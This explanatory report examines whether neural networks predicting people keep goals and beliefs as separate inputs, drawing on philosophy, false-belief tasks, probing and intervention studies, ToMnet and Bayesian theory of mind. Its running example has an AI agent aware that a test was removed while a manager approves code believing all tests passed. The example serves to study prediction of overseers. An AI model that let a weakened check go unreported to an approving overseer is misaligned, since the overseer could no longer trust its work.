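# How AI systems represent a principal's goals and knowledge as separate inputs when predicting behaviour

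## Predicting what people do from what they want and what they believe

A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a chatbot's user or the engineer who signs off on a coding agent's work. A principal who judges, corrects or approves what a system does is also an *overseer*. To be of much use to its principals, a system has to predict what they will do, including what a user will ask for next and what an overseer will accept.

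An AI system can predict what a person will do from a record of their past behaviour. It might learn that a certain manager approves changes whenever the tests pass, and learn nothing else about that manager. It can also estimate what the person wants and what they believe, then combine the two estimates to predict what they will do. People routinely predict one another this way. Whether trained neural networks do the same is an empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal when the person is the network's own overseer.

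### Goals, beliefs and actions

When someone picks up an umbrella on the way out of the house, we usually explain it by her desire to stay dry and her beliefs that it may rain and that an umbrella will help. Philosophers call this way of making sense of people folk psychology, or belief-desire psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out the traditional account, in which we predict an act from beliefs and desires by reversing the reasoning we use to explain it.

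Here, a *goal* is what an agent wants to be true, which philosophers and psychologists usually call a "desire". A *belief* is what an agent thinks is true, with some degree of confidence, whether or not it is. Someone's *knowledge* consists of their true beliefs that are based on what they saw, heard from others or worked out.

Neither a desire nor a belief by itself predicts what someone will do. McGinn points out in *Belief, Desire, and Action* that wanting to stay dry will not make you take an umbrella unless you believe that umbrellas keep you dry, and that this belief will not make you take one if you feel like getting soaked today. This dependence on belief may even be part of what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held philosophical theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes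 are likely to bring it about. The same goal can therefore lead to different actions. A woman who wants a mango may go to the fridge, to the shop or to a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

One way to tell beliefs from desires is to ask whether the mental state or the world should change when the two disagree. If a cup is empty but I believe it is full, my belief should change, whereas if I want it to be full, the cup should change. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) use it in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* to separate states that track what is probable from states that track what is valuable to the agent.

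To predict behaviour with this scheme, one has to work out what the other person wants and believes, neither of which can be observed directly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how people do this. They treat the other person as rational, work out what that person ought to believe given their situation and what they ought to want, and predict that the person will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to credit people with all the truths that bear on their interests and that their experience has made available to them. The rule leaves out false beliefs, which need a separate explanation, but that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man might believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is usually reliable.

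Peter Carruthers argued in 2025, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires works badly for habits, fast skilled movements and many emotional reactions. Some neuroscientists go further and want to replace beliefs and desires with a single kind of state, prediction. On their account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects itself to press. Yon and colleagues object that people with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel driven to take it, which is hard to describe without two kinds of state. The two-part scheme seems safe enough for considered decisions, such as whether to accept a piece of work, but if a manager approves everything by reflex, a record of that habit would be a better predictor.

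### Expected value

"She wants it and believes this will get it" gives no guidance when a person is unsure, or wants several things to different degrees. The standard way to handle both is to put numbers on the two halves. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

To calculate an action's expected value, we multiply how likely the person thinks each possible outcome is, if they take that action, by how much they value that outcome, then add up the results. P represents the person's beliefs, as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and V represents their goals. We predict that the person will choose the action with the highest expected value.

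Decision theorists usually call V "utility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the umbrella example with a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better by 4.4 to 4. A goal in this sense therefore includes how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, because the size of the differences can decide the choice. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice.

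The formula is most defensible as an account of how people *should* choose. It fails to describe how they do choose in many real situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia also notes, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A system that used it to predict people would have to allow for these failures.

### A manager and a code change

Suppose an AI agent has written a change to a program, and a manager must approve or reject it. Approving is worth +10 to the manager if the code works and −30 if it is broken. Rejecting is worth 0 either way. The manager saw all the tests pass and is 95% sure that the code works, so approval has an expected value of

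0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 9.5 − 1.5 = +8

and the manager approves. The agent, however, knows that someone removed one of the tests, and puts the chance that the code works at only 20%. A manager who knew this and drew the same conclusion would expect 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × (−30) = −22 from approving, and would reject.

A second manager only needs something to show in a demonstration. Working code is again worth +10, but broken code is worth only −2. The expected value of approving is +9.4 if this manager is 95% confident that the code works, and +0.4, still above zero, if the confidence is 20%.

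| What the manager believes | First manager (broken code: −30) | Second manager (broken code: −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw all tests pass; 95% sure the code works | +8: approves | +9.4: approves |
| Knows a test is missing; 20% sure the code works | −22: rejects | +0.4: approves |

Both managers prefer working code to a rejection, and a rejection to broken code, but they need different levels of confidence to approve. The first manager breaks even when 10*p* = 30(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of working code, and so approves only if *p* is above 75%. The second manager's break-even point is one in six, or about 17%. News that lowers the estimate from 95% to 20% therefore changes only the first manager's decision.

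If the agent uses its own 20% in the formula to predict what the first manager will do, it will wrongly predict a rejection, because that manager has not heard about the missing test. The agent needs to use the manager's 95%, even though it has good reason to think that figure is far too high. Knowing more about the code makes the agent worse at predicting the manager unless it keeps its own knowledge separate from the manager's beliefs.

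### A test in which the facts give the wrong answer

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty while studying chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, introduced the term *theory of mind*. An individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. Dennett and other commentators objected at the time that correctly predicting another's behaviour is not enough to show that an animal does this. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If I know that there is chocolate in the basket, and I see you hunting for food, I may expect you to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what you think. As long as your beliefs are true, a predictor that uses the facts and one that uses your beliefs will agree, so their scores can differ only when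 you are wrong about something.

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, turned this into an experiment for children, the *false-belief task*. In the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's retelling, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green box. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back wanting his chocolate. A child who answers from the facts will point to the green box, and a child who answers from Maxi's belief will point to the blue one. The story states Maxi's goal, so the child only has to work out what he believes.

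Wimmer and Perner then varied the character's goal but kept the false belief the same. The character now wanted either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to deceive a rival about it. The character should tell the friend the old location, where the character still thinks the object is, and tell the rival the other location, which is where the object really is, so the lie sends the rival to it. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this right 85% of the time. They were predicting what the character would say by combining one belief with two different goals.

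The version most people know dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for children with autism. Sally leaves something she wants in her basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look when she returns. Children tend to pass from about age four, and leading language models now routinely pass too. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass because, as Bloom and German stress, a child must also follow a plot with two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should.

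The approval example has the same structure. The first manager corresponds to Sally, the missing test to the move behind her back, and the agent to the child who watched it happen. A false belief shows up in behaviour only when the person's goals make it matter, so the second manager would be no use for checking whether a predictor tracks beliefs. That manager approves with either belief, and a predictor that ignored the manager's beliefs would still get the answer right.

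### Activations, probes and interventions

Even on a well-built test, a correct answer doesn't show how the predictor reached it. If the predictor is a neural network, researchers can examine its internal computations. A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns.

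A *probe* is a small classifier that, in the standard definition from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), maps a network's activations at some layer to a property of interest. To look for a manager's belief, a researcher might write a few thousand scenarios like the one above, label each by whether the manager thinks the code works, run the network on them and record the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the recordings and scores it on the rest.

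A high score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. Researchers train the probe after training the network, and the probe plays no part in producing the network's answer, which Belinkov counts among the method's main limitations. A powerful probe can also memorise its training examples, so careful studies train a second one on shuffled labels for comparison. In one experiment that Belinkov describes, probes even learned to read a property that had never varied in the networks' training data and so was of no use for the task. A network that has just processed the words "all tests passed" will probably carry some trace of them, and a probe for the manager's belief might be detecting only that trace.

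An *intervention* is an edit to a network's activations partway through its computation. The researcher then lets the remaining layers run and checks whether the output changes as hypothesized. One common edit, patching, copies in activations from a different input. For the first manager, a researcher could copy in the activations that a probe had linked to "the manager thinks the code is broken". If the network's prediction depends on those activations, it should switch from approval to rejection. If the prediction doesn't change, the probe had found something the network wasn't using at that point.

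How well a probe can read information from a model's activations does not reliably show whether changing those activations will change the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes tests on image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports experiments on a model judging whether factual statements are true. Many of the components that a truth probe relied on did not influence the model's behaviour, but a smaller set influenced both the probe and the behaviour.

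For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by other means, chiefly interventions. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful probe shows that a concept is "decodable", but claiming that the model "encodes" it requires evidence that the model uses it.

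Interventions can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes incomplete edits, which leave enough of the old information for the model to recover it, from unselective edits, which disturb other, correlated properties. Unselective edits are the greater worry in research on predicting people. A manager's beliefs about the code usually match the facts, so an edit aimed at the belief can easily shift the network's representation of the facts too. If the prediction then changes, researchers can't tell which of the two shifts caused it.

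## What it means for goals and beliefs to be separate inputs

An AI agent could predict the two managers perfectly from a table of past cases marked "approves" or "rejects", but nothing in the table would represent what either manager wants or believes. Such a predictor is a *lumped model*, which maps situations to a person's behaviour without separate parts for goals and beliefs. A predictor with *separable inputs* has one part that represents the person's goals and another that represents their beliefs, and changing either part alone correctly changes the predicted behaviour.

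### Four tests of separability

The phrase "as it should" needs spelling out. Separability comes in degrees, and four tests, each roughly harder than the one before, help to pin it down:

1. Researchers can read the person's goal and the person's belief from the predictor's internal state.
2. Changing the goal or the belief, while holding the other fixed, has the right effect on the prediction.
3. The predictor is correct about pairings of goal and belief that never occurred together in its training.
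4. The same two parts serve different tasks, such as predicting what the person will approve, what they will say and what will surprise them.

Even a lumped model can pass the read-out test. If each row of the table lists the manager's name and what the manager has heard, a probe will find both, although the model uses them only to look up the row.

Editing is more demanding, partly because some edits should change nothing. Lowering the first manager's confidence to 20% should produce a rejection, but lowering it to 80% should have no effect, because that is still above the manager's break-even point. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a model of decisions in situations such as disasters. The model has an explicit belief layer, in which each belief is a number between 0 and 1. With the observations held fixed, reversing beliefs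 close to 0 or 1 changed the predicted actions a lot, while pushing beliefs near 0.5 to one extreme had very little effect. This shows that the model uses its belief layer. But moving a belief from 0.1 to 1 is also a much bigger edit than moving it from 0.45 to 1, and the comparison doesn't establish how much either change would have affected a real person's decision.

New pairings are harder still. Suppose the training data include the first manager when confident, and the second manager both when confident and when doubtful. All three cases end in approval, so a lumped model could learn "managers approve" and fit them perfectly. It would then wrongly predict approval when the first manager hears about the missing test. A predictor with separable inputs would combine that manager's −30 for broken code with the new doubt and predict a rejection it had never seen. It would need to have learned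 the −30 from the manager's other decisions.

If a belief is a separate input, the network should reuse it across tasks. A network might instead have one representation of the manager's belief for predicting approvals and an unconnected one for predicting conversation. If researchers edited the first, the predicted decision would change, but the network would still predict that the manager would answer "yes" when asked whether the code works. The belief would look like a separate input if researchers tested either task alone. Children who passed both of Wimmer and Perner's tasks used one false belief to predict both actions and words.

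### Twenty parts or a hundred cases

The usual argument for separating goals and beliefs is that the predictor has less to store. With 10 possible goals and 10 possible states of belief, a model that lumps them together has to store an answer for each of the 100 pairings. A model that separates them needs 10 representations of goals, 10 of beliefs and a rule for combining them. If we add a third factor with 10 values, such as how much time the person has, the lumped model needs 1,000 answers, while the separated model needs 30 representations and a combining rule.

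Needing fewer training examples probably matters more than needing less storage, because a table has no entry for any pairing that training left out. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a result about how few pairings can be enough. It considers images with two attributes, such as colour and shape, and a network that represents each image as the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. If those vectors are otherwise unrelated, seeing each value in just two pairings is enough to classify all the rest. On a ten-by-ten grid, the network could classify 80 pairings it had never seen after training on 20. Predicting an action takes more than naming two attributes, however, because the expected-value formula multiplies beliefs by values. The count of "20 parts plus a rule" also leaves out any examples needed to learn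 the rule.

Neural networks sometimes learn this kind of compact representation without help. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Five hidden processes jointly generated each sequence. Each of the 432 possible symbols stood for one combination of the processes' outputs, and nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes.

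To predict well, a network had to keep track of the probable state of each of five processes, using either a joint or a factored representation. A joint representation covers every combination of states. Because each process has a three-dimensional state, this takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or numbers that can vary independently. A factored representation tracks each process separately in 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions, for a total of 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with ample room for the joint representation also used the factored one.

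### When training favours the split

In Shai and colleagues' experiment, the factored representation lost no information because the processes were conditionally independent. Once the network had seen a symbol, learning more about one process gave it no further information about the others. The researchers then broke this condition by replacing some symbols with random ones. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, which made them less accurate. When the noise was heavy, the activations later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. Transformers seem to have some bias towards factored representations, but continued training can override it.

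People's goals and beliefs break the condition constantly, because a single action is evidence about both. Suppose the agent doesn't know which manager is reviewing the code or whether that manager has heard about the missing test, and treats the four combinations as equally likely. The manager approves. That rules out only the first manager who has heard the news, and leaves three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. The chance that this is the first manager is now 1/3, and so is the chance that the manager knows about the test. If the agent keeps just those two figures and multiplies them, it gives a probability of 1/9 to the one combination it has just ruled out. A predictor with separate parts for goals and beliefs may therefore still have to record how its uncertainty about one depends on the other. (Whether further behaviour could tell the combinations apart is a separate problem.)

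Training data also have to contain enough different pairings. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on some combinations of two attributes and tested them on the others. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two of its three possible pairings, the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations and far lower on new ones. For instance, accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by around 78%. Adding up to four times as many images of the same combinations did not close the gap.

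Training on more combinations did help. When training covered between a quarter and three-quarters of the pairings, probes could read each attribute perfectly, but accuracy on unseen pairings was only 60–80%. Above three-quarters coverage, accuracy passed 90% on most datasets, and the networks' representations were close to the sum of parts in the proof. On a ten-by-ten grid, a network that already has this structure can generalise from 20 pairings, but these networks needed about 75 to acquire it. The figures are also optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose each network's best version by its score on the test itself.

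*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may pass the read-out test but fail on new pairings because it forms well-organised representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. In word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word, the vectors of related words line up in a regular pattern. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector into this pattern. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has yet shown that the same thing happens in larger networks.

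*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) suggests that goals and beliefs can be represented separately even if they are correlated in the training data. For networks that have to keep their overall activity low, the best representation gives two variables separate parts if every combination of their extreme values occurs, even if some are rare. On this account, strict managers may usually be well informed and easy-going ones badly informed, as long as the data also include some strict managers who are badly mistaken and some easy-going ones who know everything.

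Designers can also impose the split. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares a fully connected network with a modular one, whose early connections keep two inputs apart. On a region of inputs left out of training, the modular network's error was nearly as low as on inputs like those in training, while the fully connected network did not generalise. The modular network can compute fewer functions, but the restriction helped here because those functions included the correct one.

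All of this evidence comes from images, artificial sequences and simple functions. It suggests that ordinary training will favour representing goals and beliefs separately when the data cover many combinations of the two and both often change what people do. If either condition fails, a model that merges them can fit the training data just as well, so training does little to favour separating them.

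### A network with the split built in

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with separate parts for goals and beliefs and tested it on simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians walk around a map with 24 places, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the places and a list of the ones they believe are open. Every place is actually open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

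For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, picks a place in that category from those the pedestrian believes are open, and sends the pedestrian there by a nearly shortest route. As a causal graph:

preferences → category for this trip → destination ← beliefs about what is open

destination → route

The preferences here are goals in this report's sense, though Doering and colleagues call them "desires" and use "goal" for the destination. Goals and beliefs combine only in the choice of destination, and neither affects the other.

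The network reads ten past trips by the same pedestrian, five recent trips, and the current trip so far. One output stage, or *head*, estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the past trips. Another compares past trips with recent ones to estimate the probability that the pedestrian believes each place is open, since someone who often went to a café and then stopped may think it has closed. A third head predicts the destination using only these two sets of estimates and a summary of the current route. This *bottleneck* means that earlier trips can influence the prediction only through the estimated preferences and beliefs.

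During training, the simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as labels, so the network did not have to learn to separate them on its own. The most informative comparison is with a control network that had the same inputs, labels and two intermediate heads, but whose destination head read the raw summaries of earlier trips. Doering and colleagues tested both networks on two sets of beliefs that never occurred in training, each with five places closed.

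| Correct destination, unfamiliar beliefs | Familiar pedestrians, half the route | Familiar pedestrians, full route | New pedestrians, half the route | New pedestrians, full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with bottleneck | 34.38% | 51.87% | 37.99% | 55.90% |
| Control without bottleneck | 28.47% | 43.61% | 28.82% | 44.86% |
| Hand-built Bayesian model | 33.96% | 94.38% | 39.79% | 94.17% |

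The bottleneck seems to help with unfamiliar beliefs. At the full route, accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with it for pedestrians seen in training and 11 points higher for new ones. The result for new pedestrians is the closest to a test of unseen pairings, because both their preferences and their beliefs differ from those in training. But the advantage is fragile. In a separate set of runs with five random starting points, on the kinds of belief used in training, the control was more accurate (25.3% against 19.6%). When false beliefs were more common, the two were about equally accurate. Both networks were far less accurate than the hand-built model at the full route, where the pedestrian has already arrived. That model assumes people take nearly shortest paths, as these pedestrians do, whereas the networks average over the whole route and get no signal that it has ended.

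Editing the preferences worked well. When a pedestrian was halfway along the route, Doering and colleagues replaced the pedestrian's estimated preferences with ones concentrated on another category, such as food instead of classes. This raised the predicted probability of going somewhere in the new category by an average of 34 percentage points. A milder replacement, the average of the network's estimates for that category, raised it by about 15 points.

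Editing the beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the alternatives in its category as open lowered the predicted probability of that destination by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Pedestrians in the simulator never set off for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The effect was in the right direction but far too small. For familiar pedestrians, it was also only borderline significant after accounting for repeated trips by the same person.

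Doering and colleagues also checked the edited predictions against the simulator by giving a simulated pedestrian the same altered preferences or beliefs and seeing where it chose to go. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in 6–22% of cases. The destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33–47% of cases, which is above chance but far from reliable.

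### Why the belief part did so little

Part of the explanation is that the network was bad at recovering false beliefs. It scored an F1 of 33.3% at finding the places that a pedestrian believed were closed. F1 combines the share of places marked closed that the pedestrian did believe were closed with the share of all such places that the network found. Doering and colleagues point out that a predictor that marked everything open would score zero. A predictor that marked everything closed is a tougher comparison. About 13.5% of the entries are closed, so it would score around 24%, not very far below the network.

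In further experiments with many more closed places, F1 rose from 39% to 52%. Much of that rise comes from the higher share of closed places, because labelling every place closed would now score about 46%. The network picked up some information about beliefs in both settings, but not much.

In an ablation, Doering and colleagues removed the belief head, along with the recent trips that fed it, and retrained the network. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's and was slightly higher at some points on the route. Removing the preferences instead made the network much worse. They see the belief head's purpose as allowing questions such as "where would this person go if they thought the café was closed?", which a network without it has no direct way to answer.

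I think this result is discouraging for networks trained only to predict behaviour. Such a network gets no labels for beliefs, so it can develop a part that represents beliefs only if that part improves its predictions, and here the improvement would have been less than a point. The network's F1 on false beliefs even fell during training, from a peak of 40.4%, as the training process put more weight on getting the destination right.

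The ablation does not show that beliefs are unimportant for prediction in general. Removing a belief part that recovers false beliefs so poorly might not hurt prediction, even where accurate knowledge of those beliefs would help. Doering and colleagues also ran the ablation only on the kinds of belief that appeared in training, not on unfamiliar ones, where a belief part should be most useful. The pedestrians were also wrong about only three or four of the 24 places on average.

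But that last feature is common outside simulations. If a manager is mistaken about one code change in fifty, a predictor that uses the facts instead of the manager's beliefs loses at most two percentage points of accuracy, which is hardly noticeable in an average. A test for separable inputs therefore has to include far more cases where the manager is mistaken than ordinary data contain.

### ToMnet

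Training on behaviour alone can nonetheless produce predictions that allow for false beliefs, as an earlier network called ToMnet shows. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, which was trained on the behaviour of artificial agents in small grids to predict what they would do next. It summarised each agent in two lists of numbers, or *embeddings*. The character embedding came from the agent's past episodes, and the mental-state embedding came from its behaviour so far in the current one. Neither embedding corresponded specifically to goals or to beliefs.

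The agents differed in which of four objects they preferred, how much of the grid they could see, and whether they had any memory. The character embedding encoded all of these differences. Rabinowitz and colleagues at first struggled to see any structure in it. When they added a penalty limiting how much information it could hold, the embedding became much more orderly, with some dimensions tracking the type of agent and others its preferred object. But the type of agent combined sight and memory, which affect what an agent believes but are not themselves beliefs.

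"Machine Theory of Mind" also tests ToMnet on a version of the Sally–Anne test. An agent saw its preferred object, then walked away to reach another target. Sometimes the objects then swapped places. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent turned back towards the object's old location, and ToMnet predicted that it would, although ToMnet's input showed the whole grid. ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training data included no swaps.

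This is impressive for a network trained only to predict behaviour. One likely reason beliefs mattered here, when they made so little difference to the pedestrians, is that limited sight affected these agents' behaviour all the time, not just in a few unusual cases. ToMnet could have learned a general rule that agents respond to nearby changes and ignore distant ones. That rule would give the right answer on the swap test without separately representing where the agent thinks the object is. Consistent with this, ToMnet learned no sharp boundary at the edge of an agent's vision and overestimated the influence of distant changes.

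ToMnet used the same embeddings to predict an agent's next move, the object it would end up with and the parts of the grid it would visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not edit an agent's belief while holding its preference fixed, which would have tested more directly whether ToMnet represents the two separately. To get explicit reports of beliefs, they had to train another version with the agents' own reported beliefs as labels.

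### Wishful thinking, borrowed goals and habits

So far, goals and beliefs have been independent inputs that together determine the action. But what a person wants sometimes affects what they believe. In *So Good It Has to Be True*, Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017) note that in standard models of theory of mind, desires don't affect beliefs, and they tested whether people make the same assumption about others. They propose that our picture of other people may include a direct link from desire to belief, whether or not such a link exists. Sterling, Chandra and Jara-Ettinger propose that liars exploit this by telling people what they want to hear.

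Suppose the first manager's evidence supports a 70% chance that the code works. Approving would be worth 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 30 = −2, so the manager should reject. If a strong wish to finish the project raises the manager's estimate to 80%, approving seems to be worth +2 and the manager approves. A predictor that infers the manager's belief from the evidence alone will wrongly predict a rejection.

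Goals and beliefs are still distinct when wishful thinking lets one influence the other, just as height affects weight but is distinct from it. To account for this influence, the predictor's causal graph needs an extra arrow from goals to beliefs. Researchers can still set the belief to 70%, leave the goal unchanged and check that the prediction becomes a rejection. But they can no longer assume that a real person's beliefs will stay the same when that person's goals change.

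Some goals exist only because of a belief. A manager may want all the tests to pass because passing tests are a sign of working code. If the manager learns that the tests are worthless, this want should disappear, but a predictor that had stored "wants the tests to pass" as a basic goal would still predict that the manager will approve code that passes them. The predictor could avoid this error by storing only what the person wants for its own sake and deriving the rest from their beliefs, though it's often unclear which goals are basic in this sense. The manager may want working code only to please a customer, and want to please the customer only to keep a job. For predicting decisions about code, it is probably fine to treat "wants working code" as basic, as long as nothing changes with the customer.

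Limits on reasoning don't fit well under either goals or beliefs. Two managers might have the same goals and evidence, but only one works out that a missing test could hide a bug. We can describe this as a difference in belief if the belief input records each manager's conclusions as well as the evidence they saw. The predictor then needs some account of how far each manager thinks things through. Other limits affect the choice itself. A manager with fifty changes to review may never consider restoring the test and running it again, even though they would like that option best. Their goals and their beliefs about the code don't explain why they overlooked it.

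Habits are harder still, because they can leave behaviour unchanged when the goal changes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg et al., 2016) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, as expected if they pressed to get the food, but rats with extensive training continued. A predictor that responded correctly to the new goal would wrongly predict that the extensively trained rats would stop too.

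People partly allow for habit when they predict one another's behaviour. In experiments by Gershman and colleagues, participants saw someone take the same route either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94% expected the person to take the shortcut, compared with 86% after eight. Participants probably still underestimated habit, because in an earlier virtual-maze study that Gershman and colleagues cite, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later became available.

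A predictor could deal with habits by adding a third input, the person's record of past actions, and mixing two predictions:

P(action) = *w* × P(action from habit) + (1 − *w*) × P(action from goals and beliefs)

Here *w* is the weight of habit, between 0 and 1. If a manager's habit is always to approve, but their goals and beliefs would lead them to reject, a *w* of 0.4 gives a 40% chance of approval. The weight should rise with repetition. It should also rise when the person is distracted, since people's choices look more habitual in experiments that load their working memory. Goals and beliefs are still separate inputs in this model, but they no longer fully determine the prediction.

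### Do human decisions divide up like this?

Each of these repairs is reasonable on its own, but *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that we should be suspicious of a model that needs a new correction for every known bias. It proposes that values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled from the start. When a colleague criticises my idea for a tool, I have a single attachment to the idea, and it takes effort to separate my factual claims about the tool from my fondness for my own ideas. On this view, people can have clear beliefs and values, but they have to construct them, and what they construct holds only locally and may conflict with whatever else drives them.

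If this is right, the question of what someone would do with different beliefs but the same values may not always have a good answer, because changing the beliefs would also change the values, in ways that depend on the person and the subject. The essay's evidence is a few familiar examples, such as people who resist facts that threaten their politics. Most of these could be explained by a model that keeps goals and beliefs separate but lets goals influence beliefs. The essay also concedes that treating the two as separate "works to some degree".

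A defender of the two-part model can accept nearly all of this, because the four tests define separability as a property of the predictor, not of the person. Rabinowitz and colleagues observe that we understand other people without referring to their neurons, and they judge such an understanding by how useful it is for predicting and planning, not by how closely it matches the underlying mechanism.

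The approximation is more useful the fewer corrections it needs. With 10 goals and 10 states of belief, a two-part model that needs corrections for 10 of the 100 pairings still has only 30 things to learn, besides its rule. If 80 pairings need corrections, it has 100, and the lumped model is no worse. A general tendency, such as believing what one would like to be true, needs only one correction however many pairings it affects. But if goals and beliefs affect each other in ways that vary by topic and person, the corrections would use up the whole saving. I expect the two-part model to do best on narrow, deliberate decisions with familiar stakes, such as whether to approve a code change, and worst where a person's identity or politics is involved.

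## Whether behaviour alone can reveal goals and beliefs

A predictor with separate parts for goals and beliefs still has to estimate both for each new person. In simulations, researchers can supply the correct values as training labels, as they did for the pedestrians and for ToMnet's reports of beliefs. Nobody has such labels for a real manager, so an AI agent has to infer what the manager wants and believes from the manager's approvals and rejections.

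People constantly infer goals and beliefs from behaviour, and they often agree on the answer. But quite different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, and sometimes no amount of further observation will distinguish them.

### Working backwards from an action

*Bayesian theory of mind* treats inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour as running a model of decision-making in reverse. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a story about a student who leaves his office to eat at a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building,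 sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably there. A rule like "people want whatever they walk towards" could not produce this conclusion, because the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

Baker and colleagues start with a forward model, which predicts what an agent will do given its desires and beliefs. The agent sees whatever is in its line of sight and combines this with what it already believed. It then plans a route, weighing the value of each truck against a small cost for every step. It usually takes the action with the highest expected value, but not always:

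P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × EV(*a*))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". When β is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when β is 0 it chooses at random.

To reverse the model, an observer lists the possible combinations of desires and initial beliefs and gives each one a *prior*, its probability before the agent has done anything. Baker and colleagues made the priors roughly equal. The observer then uses the forward model to work out how likely the agent's actual path would be under each combination, and applies Bayes' rule:

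P(goals, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Korean food is the student's second choice, that his favourite is either Mexican or Lebanese, and that he expects either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Suppose also that each of the four combinations of favourite and expected truck has a prior of 25%, and that he makes the better choice 90% of the time.

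| Favourite | Truck he expects in the far spot | Chance he walks round | Chance he comes back | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

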